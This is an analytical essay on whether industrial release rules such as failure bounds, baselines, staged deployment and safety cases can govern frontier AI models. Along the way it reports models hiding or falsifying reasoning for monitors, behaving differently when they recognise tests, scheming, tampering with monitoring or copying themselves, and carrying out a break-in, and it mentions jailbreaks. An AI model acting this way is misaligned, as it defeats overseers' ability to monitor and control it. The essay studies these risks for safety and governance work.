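The first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced this commitment with a policy that separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It does not promise to follow the recommendations if other companies do not.

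Anthropic's reason is that the total risk depends on what every developer does. If a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones determine how fast the technology advances, and the one that stopped can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The company wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic still commits to delaying models that reach the threshold for automated research in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it must delay until it matches their safeguards. Neither commitment applies when a competitor is close behind and careless, which is when a promise to pause would put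 Anthropic at the greatest disadvantage. In that situation, it says only that it would strongly consider pausing.

The argument has force, because a pause by one company may save nobody if attackers can do the same harm with another company's model. But every company can make this argument at once. Suppose five developers each add a 0.1% yearly chance of catastrophe, for a total of about 0.5%. Each can truthfully say that stopping would leave 80% of the risk in place, but if all five continue for that reason, the full risk remains.

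Anthropic added some checks on this reasoning. It promises to disclose when a model poses a significant risk, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. When a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the trust must approve the Risk Report. Google also considers competitors, and may conclude that its own release adds little risk if a rival's public model has the same ability and weaker safeguards.

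### Sixty-five criteria from older industries

In 2025 researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, measured the published frameworks of twelve companies against practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria, and gave a supporting quotation, their reasoning and a suggested improvement for each score.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives Anthropic the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median is 18%. The researchers also calculated what an imaginary company would score if it adopted the best existing practice on every criterion:

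| Part of the framework | Median company | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Companies could improve more by copying one another's governance than by copying how they evaluate risk. Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive responsible for risk, while the median company scored zero. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, usually because it relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. Most scored close to zero on looking for previously unknown risks, which the automotive standard covers in a whole clause.

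The scores measure written commitments, so a company may do better or worse in practice. They also depend on the criteria, which the researchers took from earlier work led by Siméon Campos, who also took part in the assessment. A different group might have given more weight to the quality of a company's tests than to how the company is organised. But the method is unlikely to explain the low score for risk tolerance, since anyone can read the frameworks and see that they contain no figure for it. Anthropic and Google have since revised their frameworks, so the scores do not describe the current versions.

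### What the law requires

The European Union regulates the release decision most directly. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, and they can show that they comply by following a code of practice published in July 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. Signatories must define measurable tiers of risk, explain how they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and include a safety margin for errors in their assessments and for safeguards that work less well than expected. They may proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable, using a criterion they choose themselves, as developers do under the European rules for automated cars.

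American states mainly require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish their frameworks, including how they manage the risks of models used only inside the company. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. A company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though what counts as a violation is legally unclear.

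New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and require them to report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

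If a law penalizes companies for breaking their commitments, they have a reason to commit to less. Phrases such as "as appropriate", which SaferAI's researchers found in most frameworks, leave an auditor little to check. Companies can also keep their legal commitments separate from their voluntary ones. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers the company's legal duties, while its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go further. Anthropic likewise uses separate documents for legal requirements that differ from its policy.

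### Staff doubts about unreleased models

Mills (2026) reported in *AI employees sound alarm*, published by Axios on November 24, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe the companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

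Trial-and-error training can reward a model for cheating, including getting around safety restrictions. Developers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch such behaviour, but the sources said the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the monitors. If so, finding no cheating in the written reasoning is weaker evidence for release than it appears.

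Two dozen anonymous sources cannot show what share of the staff holds these views, and the public cannot inspect the models. In response to the concerns, OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even to its own detriment, and cited a recent model whose initial training it had delayed to improve security. It also objected that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

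The break-in at Hugging Face supports that objection, since an unreleased model carried it out. Yet some staff and researchers are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. The frameworks are less consistent about such use. OpenAI's Critical rating applies during development. Anthropic must report on internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those it has already covered, including any it uses for large-scale autonomous research. Google requires safeguards for high-risk internal uses when the danger is misalignment or automated research, but its misuse rules require them only before external release.

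## Whether these rules could govern frontier model releases

Industrial release rules work when engineers can count the miles or hours of use and know what the new system replaces, a single failure harms a limited number of people, and the operator can withdraw the system if it performs badly. Frontier models meet these conditions for some harms and some forms of release, but not for others.

### Attempts are not like miles

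Suppose a developer makes 10,000 attempts to get instructions for a dangerous pathogen from a model, and the model refuses every time. By the zero-failure bound, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that at most about 3 attempts in 10,000 succeed. If users later make ten million attempts, as many as 3,000 could succeed within that limit. To lower the limit to one success in ten million, the developer would need about 30 million test attempts, all refused.

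A developer could run 30 million tests, because computers can write the prompts and check the replies. Making the tests resemble what people will do is harder. Attackers search for prompts that work, then reuse and share them, whereas pedestrians don't search for the one gesture that makes a car accelerate. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 reliably defeats the safeguards. A random sample of 10,000 prompts would have a 90% chance of missing them all, but an attacker who found one could reuse it and succeed every time. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven developers.

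Testers can learn more from each prompt than whether the model refused it once. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability p that a given prompt produces a dangerous reply, even when p is tiny. They convert each p into the score −log(−log p), plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare such prompts are, and extend the line to predict the highest p in a much larger set of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to predict the highest p among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

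That is far better than assuming a clean test means no risk, but the method has limits. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value, and 34% were too low. The forecasts also assume that prompts in deployment come from the same distribution as the test prompts and that attackers do not adapt. According to Jones and colleagues, deployed models answer billions of requests a day, at least 11,000 times as many as the largest set for which they forecast risk.

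A single request may also be the wrong unit of exposure, because a test that scores one reply at a time can miss harm that builds up over many chats. Ziosi and colleagues describe a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations in which ChatGPT gave harmful advice and mentioned suicide 1,275 times.

### Tests that a model may recognise

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, unlike a car's brakes, which work the same way whether or not an inspector is watching. Even a very long test is then weak evidence of how the model will behave in use. Suppose a model recognises 99 tests in 100 and always behaves well in those. Of 10,000 clean results, only 100 are then informative, and the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 100.

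This matters most for harm that a model might cause on its own initiative, and less for abilities that an attacker tries to extract, where the main question is what the attacker can make the model do. Developers can also look for failures in ordinary use, where there is no test for the model to recognise. A service that handles a billion requests a day collects this evidence far faster than any fleet of cars.

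However, the developer sees only the requests and replies. If someone uses a reply in an attack months later, the developer may never connect the two. Ziosi and colleagues find that monitoring after release is still largely voluntary and fragmented, so the absence of reported harm is weak evidence that none occurred.

Developers and customers could make tests more representative by limiting what a model is used for. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, applies the idea of an operational design domain to AI. A hospital that uses a model only to summarise referral letters can test it on a random sample of those letters and count the errors. The result would not apply to a bank that uses the same model to write software. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal to regulate AI with risk budgets, makes the general point that a model's risk may change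 with the conditions of its deployment.

### What a general-purpose model replaces

A robotaxi replaces a human driver, so human driving is the natural baseline for comparing its risk. A general-purpose model replaces search engines, programmers, tutors and earlier models, and for some of its uses it replaces nothing. Its developers therefore have to choose a baseline, and their choice can determine the result of the comparison.

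One possible baseline is the harm that people could do without any such model. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from this baseline. It breaks a scenario such as a cyberattack into steps, estimates each step from historical rates, case studies and expert judgement, and then estimates how much a language model adds. The baseline stays fixed, and information already available in any library does not count against a model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses a similar idea when it asks whether a model is more than a "similarly effective alternative to existing tools".

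The method works less well for loss of control, in which an AI system acts in ways that people can no longer stop. That risk is zero without AI, so a strict comparison of this risk alone would forbid any model that might escape control, however small the chance.

For narrower tasks, developers can use human performance as the baseline. If programmers introduce a serious security flaw in 2% of changes and a model does so in 1%, the model is better at that task. But a model can write a thousand times as much code as the people it replaces, so the total number of flaws may still rise. The comparison also leaves out deliberate sabotage and other failures that are rare among human programmers.

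Developers can also compare a new model with those already available. This is reasonable when the existing models are just as capable and just as easy to misuse, since withholding one more would then prevent little harm. But each release can raise the baseline for the next. Suppose a rule lets each new model add up to 10% to the risk from the most dangerous model on the market, and four developers each release three models a year. If every model adds the full 10%, the risk triples in one year and grows almost tenfold in two, without anyone breaking the rule. If the baseline were fixed at the starting level, the same rule would block the second release.

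The European transport rule GAMAB ("at least as good overall") has a moving baseline too, but that baseline can only stay level or improve. A rule that tolerates a small increase in risk with each release lets the standard get steadily worse. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that every model may look safe under such a rule while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable, and finds that developers do not consistently state which baseline they use. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* adds that a developer can get around a limit on each increase by taking smaller steps.

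Some companies' policies let them weaken their safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* explains why this can raise the total risk even if the competitor's model is just as capable. Accidents such as bad health advice increase with the number of users, so a second careless company adds to the harm. A company can also misjudge a rival's model, which it cannot examine properly. And one company lowering its safeguards could prompt many others to lower theirs at once. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave Google a lower score on risk tolerance because it allows such comparisons.

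*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects a baseline that includes every available model, because some models with poor safeguards are already widely available and almost any new model would look acceptable beside them. A fixed baseline from before such models existed avoids this problem, but it gets harder to estimate each year as the world without AI becomes more distant.

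### When one event could kill very many people

Road deaths usually come a few at a time, so a fleet's average soon shows whether it is dangerous. With a frontier model, a single act of misuse or loss of control might kill a very large number of people. Suppose one system causes 1,000 accidents a year that each kill one person, and another has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe that kills a million. Both cause 1,000 expected deaths a year, but the second would almost certainly cause none in its first year, so that year's record would not reveal the danger.

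If the accident rate doubled, investigators would notice within a month, because they would count about 167 deaths instead of 83. A rise in the chance of catastrophe would be much harder to detect. The second system has a 99% chance of avoiding one for ten years, and if it were ten times as dangerous, it would still have a 90% chance. It would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe to show from experience alone that the yearly risk is no more than 1 in 1,000.

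Mengesha argues that learning from failures becomes undesirable or even infeasible when they are more severe and leave less time to respond. Procedures for nuclear safety and pandemic preparedness developed over decades, partly in response to accidents and outbreaks. If the first serious failure of an AI system could be catastrophic, regulators would have to prepare before it happened.

Most harm from current models does not fit this description. Faulty code, bad medical advice and fraud affect limited numbers of people and happen often enough to count, so a developer could track them much as Waymo tracks injuries. Those statistics would be useful for judging such harms, but a good record on fraud is not evidence about the risk of a pandemic.

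Infinite losses cause the same problem here as in the precautionary argument about ruin. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that the severity of human extinction seems infinite and suggests relying on ALARP instead. But ALARP requires weighing the cost of a precaution against its benefit, so someone still has to choose a finite value for the harm or a probability small enough to accept.

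### Whether a release can be undone

Staged deployment depends on the developer being able to stop it. How fully they can do so depends on whether the model runs on the developer's servers, on other people's computers, or only inside the company.

With hosted access, users send requests to a model that stays on the developer's servers. The developer can limit the number of users, add safeguards, or switch the model off within hours. Hosted access is the form of release most like a robotaxi fleet. Staged deployment works well for common failures but gives much less evidence about rare attackers. If one user in a million wants to build a biological weapon, a first stage with 10,000 users has only a 1% chance of including one, while a service with 100 million users would have about 100. If the developer vets the first users, the early record is even less representative.

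Releasing a model in stages still helps against attackers because it limits access and gives defenders more time. A developer can let defenders use a model to repair software before criminals can use it to break in. But switching a model off does not undo what it has already done. People keep the instructions it gave them, and the code it wrote stays in products that customers have bought.

Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, is close to irreversible, because anyone can copy them and run the model without the developer's monitoring. Safeguards trained into the model are also fragile. Ziosi and colleagues report that users can often restore suppressed abilities by training the model a little further. A developer could offer hosted access first and publish the weights later, but a clean record from the hosted stage would be weak evidence that publication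 is safe, because users could then modify the model and the developer would lose the controls that helped to produce that record.

The argument for publishing a model is better if the model never acquired the dangerous knowledge. Ziosi and colleagues cite emerging evidence that filtering training data can robustly keep some complex scientific knowledge out of a model, though it works less well against simpler tendencies such as toxic language. If that evidence holds up, designing models this way could limit the danger from published weights, as recalls do for cars. The developer would still have to show that nobody can easily teach the model the missing knowledge.

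Internal use exposes fewer people and lets the developer watch every action, but it also tends to involve the most capable models, often before their safeguards are finished. A company can expand a model's permissions in stages instead of its number of users, for example by letting it first read code, then change code, and finally run experiments unsupervised. This works as long as the company can revoke the permissions, and fails if the model has copied itself elsewhere or tampered with the monitoring. Ziosi and colleagues report suggestions that companies borrow oversight rules from laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens and from research on nuclear reactors, both of which control hazardous work long before it yields a product.

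### Putting a number on acceptable risk

Several researchers have tried to apply the numerical limits of older industries to frontier models. British nuclear regulators, for instance, consider the risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes similar limits, such as a maximum increase in the chance that cybercriminals use a model to cause a given amount of damage.

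A limit of this kind is defined by harm, whereas a capability threshold is defined only by what a model can do. It lets a developer treat cyberattacks and biological weapons consistently, and makes it harder for the developer to decide after testing that whatever risk it found is acceptable. *CENTRY* also divides the acceptable risk into a budget for each component of an AI system.

The hard part is estimating the risk to compare with the limit. There are few past incidents to learn from, and companies know what their models can do while governments know more about who might misuse them. A strict limit would also give companies a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest making that harder by having separate assessors estimate the probability of each step towards a biological attack, from the idea to the release of the pathogen. This prevents any one assessor from steering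 the result, but errors can compound when the estimates are multiplied. If five assessors each give half the correct figure, the product is 1/32 of the correct value.

Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then model how particular abilities could lead to harm, and use the result to set its capability thresholds. Although this would not turn the thresholds into bounds on risk, it is a sensible use of weak estimates because it would force the company to say what the thresholds are supposed to achieve and allow critics to challenge its reasoning.

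They also think regulators are the most legitimate bodies to set the limits. The people who bear the risk of a pandemic have no say in how a company internally defines "acceptable" risk, just as pedestrians have no say in how a robotaxi company defines it.

### Safety cases for frontier models

Much of the work on safety cases for frontier models builds on two papers from 2024. Clymer and colleagues focus on catastrophes, meaning thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, and on decisions about a specific period of deployment. Buhl and colleagues consider a broader range of dangers, including models helping people make weapons. Both papers cite the success of safety cases in other industries.

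Feakins and colleagues, safety assurance researchers at the University of York, object that this research uses the term "safety case" but leaves out most of the method. In aviation, engineers develop a safety case alongside the design. They identify hazards early, change the design to remove them, and keep updating the argument until the aircraft is retired. Those design decisions make the aircraft safe, and test flights are one check among many. Most safety cases for frontier models are started after the model exists and rely on tests having found no problem.

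The criticism is fair, because a developer who starts the case after training has already spent the money and can no longer change the training data without spending much more. Feakins and colleagues sketch an alternative for models that could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and for models that only appear to share their developers' aims. The argument for each hazard covers choices made during training, controls at release, and monitoring afterwards. For weapons, a developer might record that it cannot remove every dangerous text from the training data, that it trained the model to refuse, that refusals sometimes fail, and what it added to compensate. A named person then accepts the remaining risk.

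This record would help an outsider see what the developer did, but it would not show how much risk remains. Aircraft engineers can calculate how much more load a thicker part can bear. Developers are far less able to predict how a change in training affects the chance that a model deceives them. Until they can predict this better, evidence from the whole life of a model will have more gaps than the same kind of evidence for an aircraft.

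Others doubt that safety cases suit frontier models at all. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI risk researcher, has argued that safety cases make people reason worse and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case consists largely of evidence about risks, gathered throughout development. Ziosi and colleagues argue that safety cases suit mature systems and lose value when the risks are numerous, poorly defined or unknown. A safety case that addresses every known objection may then create false confidence.

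### Testing the decision-maker's understanding

A sound safety case can also fail if the person who signs it does not understand it. This risk is greater when companies are in a hurry and AI systems write the documents. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes making the decision-maker's understanding part of the evidence.

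The decision-maker would have to understand the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision itself, and why it is the right decision to consider. They would have to show that they can reason about each of these, explain it, predict the effects of a change, challenge it, and say how it would need revising. They would also list what they do not understand and whether the decision depends on it. They may reasonably trust a specialist on the details of a test, but would have to justify that trust.

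The researchers tried the method on RobotCorp, an imaginary company whose robots work alongside people. RobotCorp wants to use a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. The researchers had to consider scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues an aim the company does not share.

RobotCorp's top claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty during the lifetime of the products the agent helped to write. The team divided this allowance among causes, leaving 1 in 40,000 for scheming. Showing from experience alone that the agent meets the scheming limit would take about 120,000 three-month periods without such harm, or 30,000 years. The team recorded that the original target of 1 in 10,000 had no derivation.

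Google DeepMind had published a case that its model could not cause severe harm by scheming, and the team hoped to reuse it. But the case covered use inside Google and relied on Google's own oversight, which a customer does not get with the model. Reviewers had also taken "severe" to mean more than $1 billion, a hundred times RobotCorp's limit. So the team planned its own controls, including physical limits on the robots that software could not override, checking tools that the agent could not alter, and analysis of all the agent's changes together, in case it spread a harmful feature over several of them.

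None of these controls was supported by evidence yet, and the argument gave the required detection rate only as E, with no value. The team therefore changed the company's decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for developing the controls and gathering the evidence. This was a good outcome for the method, since a conventional process might have reached a confident conclusion that hid the same gaps. It also shows that even a small, well-defined use of a frontier model was far from meeting an industrial standard.

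The team designed tests of understanding, such as planting an error in the safety case to see whether the decision-maker finds it, but did not run them. There is some evidence that writing statements about one's own understanding helps, because team members who did so found gaps even though they had worked on the argument. It is still unclear how the method would work for a chief executive who relies on a technical director, who in turn relies on several teams.

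A decision-maker who understands that a risk figure is a guess still has no bound on the risk. But the method could stop that person from approving a release just because a long document looks complete, and could make it harder for them to claim ignorance later.

### The case against the analogy

Some critics think that frontier models are more like electricity than cars, because electricity has countless uses and nobody asked its early suppliers to predict or prevent every harm. Koessler and colleagues take the objection seriously but reply that the law already limits which consequences a supplier is responsible for. Regulators could hold developers responsible for single events that cause large-scale harm, and leave responsibility for most other uses to the businesses that build on the model. The comparison is also weakest for the dangers that matter most here, because they arise from things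 a model might do and a power station cannot, such as refusing requests, giving advice or trying to escape.

Another objection is that safety engineering deals mainly with accidents, while many risks from frontier models involve opponents who adapt. Security engineers regularly face such opponents, and they rarely claim a failure rate. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate. Borrowing only from cars and aircraft would therefore leave out some relevant experience, though the lessons from those fields would still be useful.

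In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares raise a more radical objection, that a misaligned superintelligence would overpower any oversight. If they are right, stages, monitors and recalls would all fail together, and the only option left would be refusing to build such a system. Barrett and colleagues also tried their method on this argument. They could still set out its claims and identify the less justified ones, but the evidence was mostly theory and indirect observations. People who reject the book's conclusion can still accept the narrower point that controls designed for a weaker system may fail without warning against a stronger one.

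The analogy works best for a particular use of a model, such as summarising letters or writing code under supervision, where someone can define the setting and count the errors. It is weakest for releasing the model itself, which permits all its uses at once. The table applies each industrial rule to the main combinations of harm and release.

| Harm and form of release | Withhold until bounded | Compare with a baseline | Expand in stages | Design limits and safety case |
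|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent, limited harm; hosted | Feasible for narrow uses | Works if someone counts the harm | Works | Works for a defined use |
| Frequent, limited harm; published weights | Feasible only before publication | Works for a defined use | Only before publication | Weak, since users can remove safeguards |
| Catastrophic misuse; hosted | Amounts to a ban | Needs a fixed baseline and uncertain estimates | Limits access, but a clean record proves little | Carries most of the weight, without a number |
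| Catastrophic misuse; published weights | Amounts to a ban, but has its strongest case here | Needs a fixed baseline and uncertain estimates | Fails after publication | Works only if the model lacks the ability and is hard to retrain |
| Loss of control; internal use | Must apply before training or wider permissions | No useful baseline | Works only while the company can revoke permissions | Depends on containment that the model cannot defeat |
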